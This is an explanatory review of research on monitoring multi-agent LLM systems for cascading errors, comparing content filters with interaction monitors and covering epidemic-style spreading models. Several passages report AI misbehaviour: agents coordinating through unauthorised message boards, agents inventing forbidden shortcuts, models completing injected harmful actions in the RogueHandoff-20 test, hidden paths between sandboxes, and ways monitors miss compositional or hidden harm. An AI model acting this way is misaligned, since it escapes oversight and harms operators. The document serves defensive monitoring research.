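# Monitoring multi-agent AI systems for cascading failures before explicit policy violations appear

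## What a cascade is, and why checking one message at a time reacts late

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that work on a task together and exchange messages, files, memory or tool results. Each agent is usually a large language model that software runs in a loop, so that the agent plans a step, acts (for example, by querying a database or sending an email), reads the result and plans again. Business use of these systems is still at an early stage. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted companies for *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework that the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, and found that few connected their agents by design. The exceptions were mostly coding tools, in which one agent gives sub-tasks to several others, and assistants that encounter each other's work in shared documents, calendars and codebases.

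To notice when such a group goes wrong, operators commonly use a content filter, which checks messages, tool calls or reasoning and flags whatever looks forbidden. An interaction monitor instead tracks who influences whom, how strongly, and how this changes over time. Its advocates hope to find a precursor, meaning a measurable change that comes before the explicit violation. The explicit violation is the first message or action that a stated rule or a content classifier would mark as forbidden. The advocates' argument against content filters starts with how errors move between agents.

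### How an error travels

A language model works from its context, the text it receives before it writes. One agent influences another by getting text into that context. It can send a message, run a tool whose output the other agent reads, edit a shared file, or leave a note in shared memory that a different agent finds days later. Reid and colleagues count all of these as links between agents, however they are implemented.

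A cascade is a failure that grows as agents reuse and pass on another agent's error or unsafe plan. A lone agent that misreads a number produces one wrong answer, but in a system of agents, the next agent may accept that number as valid input, and the agent after that may build on both agents' outputs.

Taking up an error involves more than repeating it. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, treat an agent as having adopted a false claim if its output logically implies the claim, or if its conclusion would collapse once someone removed the claim from its context. Under the second condition an agent can depend on a wrong figure without ever mentioning it, so a search for the figure would find nothing. They call the average probability of adoption across the agents the system's error coverage. If coverage stays above a chosen threshold for a set number of rounds, the system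 has reached false consensus. (A round is one step of interaction in which agents send or receive messages.)

Receiving agents often don't catch the mistake. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, an earlier Gradient Institute report (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), explains why. Language models have uneven abilities, so an agent that analyses markets well may still misread a bar chart, and the receiving agent typically accepts the result without the sanity check a human colleague might make. The institute's 2026 report cites a measurement by Barrak of a pipeline with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed plan in the first step was the largest single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors that reached them.

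Cascading reliability failures are one of six failure modes in the 2025 report. In the other five, agents misunderstand each other's messages, share blind spots because they run on similar models, drift towards views their peers have already voiced, guess poorly about what other agents know, or pursue separate goals that conflict. In practice these failures combine, as when agents with a shared blind spot miss an error and conformity then entrenches it.

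In *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) sort the risks by scale instead. The micro level covers exchanges between two to five agents, the meso level groups of dozens to hundreds, and the macro level system-wide problems such as collusion and polarization. They put false consensus and cascading loss of reliability at the meso level, although the mechanism doesn't require that many agents. Their list of observable effects is more useful for monitoring. Errors should become more correlated across agents and cluster in time during a cascade, and the variety of hypotheses should shrink during a false consensus. They also propose measuring contagion velocity, the time an error takes to reach half the agents. They ran no experiments, so these are candidate warning signs, and there is no evidence yet that any of them appears early enough to help.

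### A purchase in five rounds

In an example adapted from the 2025 report by Reid and colleagues, five agents prepare a purchase for a manufacturer. The company's only relevant rule is that a payment above $100,000 needs a named manager's approval.

In round 1 the forecasting agent reads a sales chart, misreads 10.5K as 105K, and reports expected demand of 105,000 units. In round 2 the planning agent draws up a parts list with 105,000 casings. In round 3 the sourcing agent gets a quote of $4 per casing, or $420,000 in total. In round 4 the reviewing agent compares the forecast, the parts list and the quote, finds the same quantity in all three, and reports that the quantities are confirmed. In round 5 the payment agent treats this confirmation as the approval the rule requires and pays.

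With the correct figure, the bill would have been $42,000, which needs no approval. Every message before the payment is polite, permitted and consistent with the one before it. Yet the error has reached more than half the agents by round 3 and four of the five by round 4.

Lead time is the time, or number of rounds, between an alarm and the event it is meant to precede. Here the event is the payment in round 5, so an alarm in round 3 has a lead time of two rounds. The table gives the earliest round in which each type of monitor could react, and what it would need in order to do so.

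| Monitor | Earliest alarm | What it needs | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content filter that checks each message against the rule | Round 5 | The rule on payments | 0 rounds |
| Content filter that checks each figure against a normal range | Round 1 | Records of past demand | 4 rounds |
| Content filter that reads the agents' reasoning | Round 1 | A written sign of doubt about the chart | 4 rounds |
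| Content filter that reads the whole run so far | Round 3 | The rule, and the inference that this quote leads to this payment | 2 rounds |
| Interaction monitor | Round 3 | Healthy purchases in which agents usually go back to the source | 2 rounds |

The interaction monitor's alarm is the least certain of these. If the forecasting agent had read the chart correctly, the same five agents could have sent much the same messages in the same order, since it is normal for two agents to build on a third's work. The pattern is a warning only if error-free purchases look different, for example, if the planning agent normally reopens the chart or questions the forecast. An interaction monitor therefore depends on a good record of normal work, and on cascades changing the interaction in some way that a correct figure would not.

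### Why critics call message-by-message checks reactive

The sharpest criticism of auditing single messages comes from Luo, Fan and colleagues (2026), who call it "inherently reactive and lagging" in *Auditing Cascading Risks in Multi-Agent Systems via Semantic-Geometric Co-Evolution*. The criticism rests on several separate arguments, some stronger than others.

The best-supported reason is that harm can come from a combination of harmless parts. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) formalizes this by calling a property compositional if a system has it whenever each of its agents does. It then shows that safety is not compositional by constructing two agents that are each safe on every input but form an unsafe system together. Certifying agents one by one therefore cannot certify the group.

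The same structure occurs with a single agent. *SEAM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer through its screen, uses tasks in which the user's instruction and each screen are harmless on their own but harmful together. One page gives a fact about a person, another gives a fact about an item, and a third connects the two. An allergy and an ingredient would fit this pattern. Each task has a benign twin with one fact changed, so an agent cannot score well by refusing everything. *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (Hu and Wang, 2026) proves that if the single messages of harmful and healthy runs are statistically alike, a monitor that reads one message at a time cannot reliably tell the runs apart, however good its classifier is. In the purchase example, the $420,000 quote and the colleague's confirmation are each legitimate, but the problem arises when the confirmation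 is used as approval for the quote.

A filter that reads only messages also misses influence that travels by other routes. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes errors that spread through shared memory and the document collections that agents search, when one agent stores an unverified claim and others later retrieve it as a premise. In *Agentic Microphysics*, Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026) list the design choices that shape influence, only some of which a message log captures: who can address whom, which outputs each agent can see, who acts first, what stays in memory, and which tools the agents share.

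Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital environment. One fabrication became a convention that the agents treated as fact and defended against correction. Still, this argument is about which content the filter covers. An operator could answer it by extending the filter to files and memory, which an interaction monitor would also miss if it built its network from messages alone.

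Agreement causes a subtler problem, because it can look like confirmation. The reviewing agent in round 4 found the same quantity in three documents, but all three came from one reading of one chart. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) reports an experiment in which several agents drawing on a shared feed accepted a rumour more than half the time under majority voting. Review by a judge model with access to the original material did not bring acceptance below half either.

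Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, put a number on the loss. Across ten language-model judges, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, and they estimate that the ten carry roughly as much statistical information as 3.5 independent judges. The standard formula for equally correlated observations gives the same answer. With *n* judges and an average correlation of *ρ*, the effective number is

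n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5.

When the correlation is 1, the effective number of judges is 1, however many take part. This is the case for the three documents in the purchase. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, makes the same point about debate between agents, where consensus by mutual persuasion "adds confidence without adding evidence". A content filter that tests whether a message fits the rest of the conversation will pass the wrong figure more readily in round 4 than in round 1, because more of the conversation supports it by then.

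The last argument is true by definition. If a filter raises its alarm on the first message that breaks a rule, the alarm and the violation are the same event, so the lead time is zero, or negative if the filter reads messages in batches after delivery. Such a filter can still be useful. A check that holds the $420,000 payment until it finds a manager's approval would stop the payment without any early warning.

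Such a check misses damage that breaks no rule. In the original version of the example, the agents placed rush orders, reorganised the factory schedule and booked a fleet of trucks before a human noticed anything, and none of those steps necessarily broke a rule. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* argues that the need for monitoring depends on how reversible an action is, and lists payments, deletions and sent communications as irreversible. It recommends checks before an action, during it and across several steps, because no single check catches every kind of failure.

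### The reply on behalf of content filters

A content filter can read the last fifty messages, the whole run so far, or the reasoning an agent writes before it acts, though most of these arguments assume it compares a single message with a list of prohibitions. It can also flag something that breaks no rule, such as an implausible quantity. The ordinary controls for cascading errors that Reid and colleagues list include range checks at each handoff and judge models that flag implausible outputs. Either could catch the 105,000 units in round 1, before an interaction monitor has any interaction to measure.

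A filter that matches rules has zero lead time, but one that estimates risk can warn before a violation. In experiments by Luo and colleagues, a baseline that used only the content of messages raised its alarm 5.8 rounds before the first explicit violation in attacked runs, so it was hardly reactive. Their own method warned even earlier.

A wider view also has limits. Hu and Wang found that monitors with access to a full run could still miss harm in a form they did not decode. An agent's written reasoning helps only if it reflects what drives the agent, and the companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic research suggesting that it does not always do so. Bisconti and colleagues add that a supervising model may share the biases of the agents it supervises. The correlated errors of the ten judges make this concern more concrete.

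So the criticism that content filters react late applies mainly to those that judge one message at a time by fixed rules, and less to filters that read more and predict more. Many interaction monitors also read content, because they have to compare the texts of messages to measure which agents influence which. But they judge the pattern of influence rather than whether the text is acceptable. A fair test of a new interaction monitor would compare it with a content filter that has the same records up to the same moment, because a filter that sees only one message is easy to outperform.

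### An attack, a failed task and a broken rule

Papers on cascades often conflate attacks, failed tasks and broken rules. An attack is someone's attempt to make the system misbehave. A failed task is a result the user did not want, and a broken rule is an explicit policy violation. The purchase involves a failed task and a broken rule, but no attack.

Small changes to the example show that a task failure, a rule violation and an attack can occur separately. If casings cost 50 cents, the bill comes to $52,500, which is below the limit, so the company buys ten times the parts it needs without breaking its rule. If demand is actually 105,000 units, the purchase is correct, but the payment agent still breaks the rule by paying without approval. If an attacker plants the false figure and the reviewing agent reopens the chart and corrects it, the task succeeds and no agent breaks a rule.

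A monitor's score therefore depends on the event its designers chose. Many experiments use injected failures, which experimenters cause by planting an error, an attack or a compromised agent. Others study natural failures, which arise without any planted attack. Injected failures are convenient because the experimenters know which round the trouble began in. But a monitor may learn to recognise signs of the planting, such as an unusually insistent agent, and then miss a failure that begins when an agent accidentally misreads something.

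Bisconti and colleagues see attacks and spontaneous failures as a continuum, since an attacker exploits the same feedback and imitation that cause spontaneous failures. If they are right, a monitor that detects those mechanisms should work on both. Testing this requires separate results for injected and natural failures.

Lead time also depends on which event it is measured to. An explicit violation happens in a definite round, but a failed task has no such obvious moment. The purchase was heading for failure from round 1, though any agent could have rescued it until round 5. Two researchers could record the same alarm in the same run and report different lead times because they dated the failure differently.

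### How to score a monitor

Most monitors give each run a risk score. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a monitor scores a randomly chosen bad run above a randomly chosen good one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For example, if three bad runs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four good runs score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, there are twelve pairs of one bad and one good run. The first bad run scores above all four good ones, and the other two each score above three, so the monitor ranks ten of the twelve pairs correctly and its AUROC is about 0.83.

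To act on the scores, an operator must choose a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor catches two of the three bad runs but also flags one of the four healthy ones. Its false positive rate, the share of healthy runs it flags, is therefore 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.8 removes the false alarm, but the monitor then catches only one bad run.

Even a small false positive rate can produce more false alarms than an operator can handle, because most runs are healthy. If ten of 1,000 runs are bad, a monitor that catches eight of them with a 5% false positive rate also raises about 50 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in seven is real. Partnership on AI warns that poorly calibrated monitoring may overwhelm users and operators in this way.

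Neither number measures how early a monitor detects a failure. A monitor can reach an AUROC of 0.95 by reading complete runs, including the payment, and still be useless for early warning. To warn early, it must decide from a prefix, the part of the run that has happened so far.

Lead time alone can also mislead. A monitor that sounds an alarm in round 1 of every purchase achieves the maximum lead time of four rounds, but its false positive rate is 100%. Averaging lead time over only the runs each monitor caught can also hide missed runs. If one monitor catches two of ten bad runs four rounds ahead, and another catches nine of the ten two rounds ahead, the first looks twice as good by this average, although it missed eight cascades and the other missed one.

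## Theory: when an error should spread, and what should be visible beforehand

Most attempts to forecast cascades borrow from epidemiology. A disease spreads if each case causes, on average, more than one new case before the patient recovers, and otherwise it dies out. If errors pass between agents in a similar way, a few measurable quantities should determine whether an error will spread. A monitor could watch those quantities and warn before any agent breaks a rule.

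### The spreading threshold

Xie and colleagues follow one false claim at a time and track the probability that each agent has adopted it. In each round, an agent that holds the claim has probability *d*, the correction rate, of dropping it, whether by forgetting, correcting itself or checking a source. An agent that doesn't hold the claim has probability *b*, the adoption rate, of taking it up from each holder whose output it reads.

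The interaction matrix *A* records who reads whom. It has one row and one column per agent, with a 1 where the row's agent reads the column's agent and a 0 elsewhere. If *sᵢ* is the probability that agent *i* holds the claim, its value in the next round is

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − d) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ (1 − b sⱼ(t))],

where the product runs over all agents *j* that agent *i* reads. The bracket is the chance that at least one of them passes the claim on. For example, if *b* is 0.1 and an agent reads two others that both certainly hold the claim, the chance is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. This calculation treats the two attempts as independent, which is doubtful for agents that run on the same model.

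While the claim is still rare, the bracket is close to a simple sum (0.19 is nearly 0.1 + 0.1), and almost every agent is still free to adopt. The equation for the whole group then becomes

s(t+1) ≈ [(1 − d) I + bA] s(t),

where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves each agent's own value unchanged. Whether the error grows depends on what happens when one multiplies by this matrix again and again.

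We can answer that question with the spectral radius of *A*, the largest absolute value among the matrix's eigenvalues. If every agent starts with a number and repeatedly replaces it with the sum of the numbers of the agents it reads, the spectral radius is the factor by which the numbers grow per round in the long run. If five agents all read each other, each adds up four numbers, so the radius is 4. If a hub exchanges messages with four partners that never message each other, the radius is only 2. When the hub starts with 1 and the partners with 0, each partner has 1 after one round and the hub has 4 after two, so the numbers quadruple every two rounds.

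If *r* is the spectral radius, a rare error grows or shrinks by a factor of 1 − *d* + *br* per round. It spreads when this factor exceeds 1, so the condition for spreading is *br* > *d*. The table applies this condition to *b* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.3.

| Five agents | Spectral radius | *b* × radius | Growth factor per round | Prediction for a rare error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All read each other | 4 | 0.4 | 1.1 | Grows |
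| Hub with four partners | 2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | Dies out |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | Dies out |

The same agents, with the same habits of adopting and correcting, can therefore amplify an error in one arrangement and extinguish it in another.

The difference takes time to show. Suppose only one agent holds the claim at the start, and that this agent is the hub in the hub arrangement. After one round, the expected number of holders is 1.1 in both groups, because the original agent still holds the claim with probability 0.7 and each of the other four has picked it up with probability 0.1. By round 3, the expected number is 1.14 in the fully connected group and 0.92 in the hub group. A monitor that counted holders could barely distinguish the two groups in the first rounds.

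Above the threshold, the error no longer dies out, but it doesn't necessarily take over. In the full equation, the fully connected group settles at a point where each agent has about a 22% probability of holding the claim, which is far from false consensus.

### What a one-way chain shows

In a one-way chain, each agent reads only the agent before it. Repeated summing shifts the numbers along the chain until none are left, so the spectral radius is 0 and no adoption rate can reach the threshold. An error can still travel from the first agent to the last. Xie and colleagues fitted their model to a chain of five agents and found an adoption rate of 0.92. At that rate, a claim would reach the fifth agent about 72% of the time (0.92⁴) even if each link had only one chance to pass it on. In their experiment, 92% of the agents had adopted the claim by the final round.

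The threshold measures feedback, which occurs when an error can return through other agents to those that already held it and so keep itself going. A workflow where work only moves forward has no feedback, so its radius is always 0. The purchase of 105,000 casings was a workflow of this kind, so it counted as safe under the threshold even though the company paid ten times too much.

Passing work along a chain can also reduce errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains in which each language model revised the answers of the models before it, and scored every factual claim for support. In chains of three agents, the average hallucination score (higher means less support) fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last. Accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the later agents removed unsupported claims but lost some correct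 ones. Every agent in these chains also saw the original question, which may have helped, whereas in the purchase no agent after the forecasting agent looked at the chart.

### How well the model fits

To fit the model, Xie and colleagues gave one agent a random codeword and counted another agent as infected once its output contained the exact codeword. They tested four networks of five agents each, with 20 five-round trials per network. They then searched for the values of *b* and *d* that best reproduced the average share of infected agents in each round.

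The predicted and observed coverage curves match closely. The typical gap (root mean squared error) was about 3 percentage points for the hub and the chain, 4 for the fully connected group, and 7 for a chain with some backward links. But each fit adjusted two parameters to match only four points, and the model was never tested on runs that weren't used to fit it. On logs of real attacks, where the planted text was a plausible instruction instead of a codeword, the typical gap rose to about 17 points.

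A bigger problem for early warning is that the codeword experiment barely tests the threshold. Agents have no reason to reject a meaningless codeword, so the fitted correction rates were only between 0 and 0.025. With so little correction, any network with feedback is far above the threshold unless adoption is extremely rare. The experiment supports the model's description of fast spread, but it doesn't show that errors die out where the model predicts.

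The best evidence on that comes from runs with a defence that splits messages into single claims, checks them and blocks the false ones. The defence cut the fitted adoption rate from 0.42 in LangGraph and 0.26 in AutoGen, two agent frameworks, to between 0.04 and 0.07. Final coverage fell from around 80% to between 4% and 18%. Yet the margin *br* − *d* stayed positive in every case, so the threshold predicted growth even where only 4% of agents ended up infected. The size of the margin was more informative than its sign. It was 0.65 and 0.68 without the defence, and 0.07 to 0.15 with it. A margin of 0.07 means growth of 7% per round, which would hardly be visible in a short run. Xie and colleagues call their indicator a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

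The threshold also doesn't depend on where an error starts, because the network has the same spectral radius whichever agent goes wrong first. In LangGraph, the infection rate was 100% when an error was planted in the supervising agent and 9.7% when it was planted in a worker. In CrewAI, which also has a hub, the rates were 100% and 15.9%. This comparison is more useful than the threshold for deciding which agents to watch most closely.

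Live monitoring is also difficult in practice. Message logs are enough to construct *A*, but estimating *b* and *d* requires knowing which claim is false and which agents have adopted it, and nobody has that information yet during a live run. An operator could plant harmless test errors in advance, estimate the two rates, and use them to compare designs. That would help to decide which agents should read each other, but it would not reveal whether a cascade had begun in a live run.

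### A threshold that is met by construction

*Contagion Networks* (Liu, 2026) applies the spectral radius to preferences instead of false claims. Three agents answer tasks with one of five strategies, such as reasoning step by step or citing evidence. Another agent picks the better of two answers, and the answering agent then uses the winning strategy slightly more often and the losing one slightly less. After 20 rounds, Liu measures how far this mix of strategies has moved and enters the result in a matrix of who influences whom. If the matrix's spectral radius is above 1, it counts as a cascade. The spectral radius was 1.39 for three copies of DeepSeek-chat and 1.30 for a group of GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude.

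However, Liu also enters a 1 for each agent's influence on itself. In a fully connected group, any positive influence between agents then pushes the radius above 1, and Liu concedes that the criterion is "nearly tautological". Without these entries the two values are 0.39 and 0.30, well below the usual threshold of 1.

A control experiment weakens the result further. Liu replaced the evaluating agents with coin flips, so that no preference could spread, and the original calculation still gave about 1.19. Random wins and losses also shift an agent's mix of strategies, and the measure counts that drift as influence. When Liu let three agents evaluate each other in a fully connected group, the diversity of their strategies fell by only 0.9% to 1.6%, and Liu ran that experiment only once.

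Agents change their outputs from round to round for many reasons besides influence from other agents. The scores from any monitor that measures influence as change are therefore hard to interpret without a baseline from agents that cannot influence each other.

### Reproduction numbers and the entropy of answers

In epidemiology, the reproduction number is the average number of new cases that one case causes. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) adapts it to false claims. Its model gives each pair of agents a probability that one adopts a claim from the other, based on the sender's confidence, how much the two agents disagree, and their positions in the network. The reproduction number is the sum of these probabilities divided by the number of agents. If it is above 1, false claims should keep spreading.

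This average can miss a spreading error because it gives the hub no more weight than any other agent. In the earlier example of a hub with four partners, if each of the eight directed links passes on a claim with probability 0.55, the average is 8 × 0.55 / 5 = 0.88, which suggests that errors die out. But the spectral radius of the same matrix is 2 × 0.55 = 1.1, so they grow.

Jamshidi had six agents, built on three models, discuss 1,317 factual questions over five rounds. Some runs were clean. In others, one compromised agent planted false claims, two did so in coordination, or an attacker corrupted the judge that verified claims. The table shows the results without any defence. "Growth" is the hallucination rate in the last round divided by the rate in the first.

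| Scenario | Hallucination rate | Reproduction number | Growth | Entropy of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.018 | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.166 |
| Two coordinated agents | 0.097 | 0.81 | 1.12 | 0.283 |
| One planted source | 0.128 | 1.04 | 1.28 | 0.623 |
| Corrupted judge | 0.164 | 1.21 | 1.45 | 0.698 |

The reproduction number ranks the scenarios correctly, but hallucinations can grow even when it is below 1. In the coordinated attack, they grew by 12% with a reproduction number of 0.81. When Jamshidi compared networks under attack, hallucinations among agents in a ring grew by 18% with a reproduction number of 0.86. One possible reason is that agents keep making new errors while old ones spread, so the total can rise even if each error eventually stops spreading.

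Some of the values are also hard to interpret. For clean runs, Jamshidi reports a reproduction number of 0.34 in one comparison and 0.04 in another. An agent working alone also gets 0.34, although it has no other agent to pass an error to.

The last column of the table holds a different candidate precursor. Entropy measures how varied the agents' answers are. If a share *p* of the agents gives a certain answer, the entropy is

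H = −Σ p log p,

summed over all the different answers. With six agents and natural logarithms, it is 0 if all six agree, 0.45 if one dissents, 0.69 if they split three against three, and 1.79 if everyone gives a different answer. Bisconti and colleagues expected the variety of hypotheses to shrink during a false consensus, and Jamshidi describes the same danger as diversity collapse. On this view, falling entropy should be a warning sign.

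In Jamshidi's measurements, by contrast, entropy was lowest in the clean runs and higher in every attack. The defence, which checks claims and reduces the influence of unreliable agents, lowered hallucinations and raised entropy further. The likely explanation is that competent agents mostly agree on factual questions because they get the answer right, and an attack disrupts that agreement. A monitor that raised an alarm at low entropy would mainly flag healthy runs.

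Reversing the rule would not solve the problem either, because the coordinated attack, the one designed to create a false consensus, had the entropy closest to that of a clean run. These figures are also averages over whole scenarios, so they don't show how early a warning would come. A sudden fall in entropy within one run might still be a useful sign, particularly if the agents converge without new evidence. Testing this would require tracking entropy round by round, both in runs that end in a correct consensus and in runs that end in a false one.

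### Estimating risk before any message

*Before Agents Speak* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents HalluProp, which estimates each agent's risk of a wrong answer before the agents exchange any messages. HalluProp uses only the instructions that define each agent's role, the user's question, and the network of who can write to whom.

The estimate starts with each agent on its own. A text encoder turns the agent's role and the question into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. A trained filter then splits the role into a part that fits the question and a remainder that doesn't. A chemist's role, for instance, should fit a question about acids better than one about contract law. The estimate assigns a high intrinsic risk to an agent with a large remainder and little relevant competence.

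HalluProp then estimates how easily an error would cross each link. This depends on the sender's role, the receiver's role, and how many links each of them has. Finally, it combines the two kinds of risk:

hᵢ = 1 − (1 − πᵢ) × ∏ (1 − tⱼᵢ hⱼ),

where *πᵢ* is the agent's intrinsic risk, *hⱼ* is the total risk of an agent it reads, and *tⱼᵢ* is the chance that an error crosses from *j* to *i*. Suppose an agent has an intrinsic risk of 0.1 and reads one colleague, whose total risk is 0.5, over a link that passes on 40% of errors. Its total risk is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28. Because agents often read each other in loops, the program repeats the calculation several times. Accuracy stopped improving noticeably after three repetitions.

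This is nearly the adoption formula of Xie and colleagues, but without a correction rate. In HalluProp, contact with other agents can only raise an agent's risk, so a careful reviewer that catches another agent's mistakes cannot lower the estimate.

Lin and colleagues tested HalluProp on groups of three to seven agents that answered general, mathematical and medical questions. AUROC averaged 0.846 and ranged from 0.745 for Llama-3-8B on medical questions to 0.915 for GPT-4o on general ones. This score compares agents, not runs, so it doesn't show how well HalluProp would separate failed runs from successful ones.

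The test was also easier than many real deployments because Lin and colleagues deliberately gave some agents roles with irrelevant or misleading content, and a program that compares roles with questions is well suited to detecting these. Still, including the network helped considerably. When they switched off the spread of risk between agents, the average AUROC with GPT-3.5-turbo fell from 0.848 to 0.669.

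The estimates also helped in choosing where to intervene. Cutting the outgoing links of the riskiest agent gave an average accuracy of 63.6%, about the same as GUARDIAN (63.5%), a method that has to observe the agents' interaction first. Giving that agent a more cautious role instead raised accuracy to 67.6%. The diagnosis took less than a second, while the methods that monitor a whole run took at least 53 seconds.

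HalluProp cannot react to events. In the purchase, it would give the forecasting agent the same risk whether it read the chart as 10.5K or as 105K, because the roles, the question and the network are identical in both cases. It can identify a badly designed team as early as any monitor could, but it will rate a well-designed team as safe even when that team makes an accidental mistake.

### An epidemic of unsafe plans

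In September 2026, Wu, Ying and colleagues at Zhuque Lab, part of the Chinese technology company Tencent, proposed that unsafe plans spread between agents in the same way as false claims. They wrote *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* in response to incidents in which OpenAI's agents coordinated through unauthorised message boards, and wanted to explain how agents that usually behave well alone could go wrong in large numbers.

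The account has three parts. In an accidental mutation, one agent comes up with a forbidden shortcut during ordinary work, such as trying to obtain restricted answers instead of solving the problem. Contagion follows if other agents see the plan, act on it and pass it on. Recovery happens when an agent notices something is wrong and stops, although in the mathematical model it also includes an operator isolating or resetting the agent. The models' weights never change, and the unsafe plan exists only in the text the agents are working from.

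Mutation can be very rare for a single agent and still be likely in a large group. If an agent invents a forbidden shortcut once in 100,000 decisions, a group that makes 100,000 independent decisions has a 63% chance of producing at least one. How far the shortcut then spreads depends on the reproduction number. In the simplest case, this is the number of other sessions (continuous runs of work by one agent) that an affected agent hands work to before it recovers, multiplied by the chance that each adopts the shortcut. With four handoffs and a 20% chance of adoption, the reproduction number is 0.8. At 30%, it is 1.2, and a large outbreak becomes possible.

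Outbreaks need not be small even when the reproduction number, *R*, is below 1. The expected total number of affected sessions, including the first, is 1 / (1 − *R*), so one mutation leads to five affected sessions on average when *R* is 0.8 and ten when it is 0.9. For groups containing different models, Wu and colleagues put the rates for each pair of models in a matrix and use its spectral radius as the reproduction number, which avoids the problem with simple averages.

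They tested two parts of this account separately, starting with whether agents that are supposed to work alone can reach each other. They examined 14 setups that researchers and companies use to evaluate agents, and ran probes on some of them. In the default setup of mini-SWE-agent, a coding agent, two supposedly separate software containers shared a network, and a program in one could read fresh information from the other in all three attempts. The researchers supplied the address and no language model took part, so the probe shows that a path exists but not that an agent would find it. The path is still a problem for an interaction monitor, because its interaction graph would contain no link between these two agents and any spectral radius computed from the graph would be wrong.

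The other factor was whether an agent adopts an unsafe plan once it sees one. To test this, Wu and colleagues built RogueHandoff-20, which has 20 scenarios in areas such as cloud recovery, finance and medical communication. A version of the Qwen model with weakened refusals first worked on each scenario, producing a history that ended with a harmful action it had requested but not yet carried out. The tested model then received this history as its own earlier work, with the single instruction "Continue." A protected log recorded whether the tested model carried out the harmful action.

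The four model services in the main comparison caused harm in 0–5% of scenarios on normal tasks and in 40–95% after the injected harmful history. Depending on the model, the rate after that history was 5 to 45 percentage points higher than after a plain request for the same harmful action.

With 20 scenarios and one attempt at each, every scenario counts for five percentage points, so the smallest difference from a plain request is a single scenario. A model that causes no harm in 20 attempts at normal tasks could still have a true rate of harm of up to about 14%, so the experiment cannot establish how rare spontaneous mutations are. The injected history was also an unusually strong form of exposure, because the model found the harmful action already half done in what appeared to be its own work. A message from another agent might be much easier to reject.

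Wu and colleagues showed that models can be highly susceptible and that hidden paths exist, which makes a self-sustaining outbreak plausible. They acknowledge that they did not show one. In their experiment, no agent invented the plan by itself and then found and persuaded another agent, and no affected agent passed the plan on to a third. Estimating a reproduction number would require recording a large group of agents and measuring how often affected agents pass on their work and how quickly they recover.

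### Critical slowing down

The approaches so far are meant to calculate whether an error would spread, but another approach requires no knowledge of the error. Many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point, which researchers call critical slowing down. Ecologists have looked for it in lakes and fisheries, hoping to recognise a coming collapse from ordinary fluctuations.

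A one-line model shows how it works:

x(t+1) = a x(t) + noise.

Here *x* is the distance from the normal state, such as how many more unresolved contradictions there are between agents than usual. The number *a*, between 0 and 1, is the share of a disturbance that remains after one round. A disturbance shrinks by half in one round at *a* = 0.5, but takes between six and seven rounds to do so at *a* = 0.9.

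Slow recovery raises the variance of the data, because new disturbances arrive before earlier ones have faded. In the steady state, the variance *V* satisfies V = a²V + N, where *N* is the variance of the noise, so V = N / (1 − a²). This is 1.33 times the variance of the noise at *a* = 0.5, and 5.26 times at *a* = 0.9. Slow recovery also makes successive values more alike. In this model their correlation, called the lag-1 autocorrelation, equals *a*.

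For a rare error, *a* corresponds to the growth factor that determines the spreading threshold, 1 − *d* + *br*. In the hub arrangement with *b* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.3, this factor is 0.9, and a small mistake takes between six and seven rounds to fade by half. If agents gradually came to trust each other more and *b* rose to 0.14, the factor would be 0.98 and the same fading would take 34 rounds. An operator might notice that ordinary mistakes were taking longer to fade before any of them spread through the system.

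*Human Values Matter* (2026) applies the idea to language models with an autocorrelation test on communities of agents. In practice, any such test needs many rounds of data. With *n* rounds, the standard error of an estimate of *a* is roughly √((1 − a²) / n). For *a* = 0.5 this is about 0.39 after five rounds, so one short run cannot distinguish a healthy 0.5 from a worrying 0.9. After 100 rounds it is about 0.09, which is good enough, but many tasks end long before that. An operator with thousands of short runs could pool them, provided that they are similar.

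More data would not help if the system never slows down. In *Early warning signals*, Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013) reviewed the ecological evidence and found a core of well-studied cases that combine a sudden shift, critical slowing down, and a gradual change that pushes the system past a tipping point. Outside this core, some systems slow down without shifting. Others shift abruptly without slowing down, for example when a large shock or a run of random fluctuations pushes them into a new state while they can still recover normally from small disturbances.

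Many cascades among agents look more like a shock than a gradual approach to a tipping point. When an attacker plants a false claim in a group that is already above the spreading threshold, the cascade can start without any gradual change beforehand. The misread chart is similar, because the agents were just as ready to accept a wrong figure the day before. A one-way chain has no tipping point to approach, because its growth factor stays at 1 − *d* however high the adoption rate is.

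The signal is more likely to appear in systems that run for weeks and keep a shared memory. If agents check their sources less often as the memory fills up, the correction rate falls gradually, and everyday mistakes should last a little longer each week.

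## Simulated cascades: warning signs in the shape of the communication network

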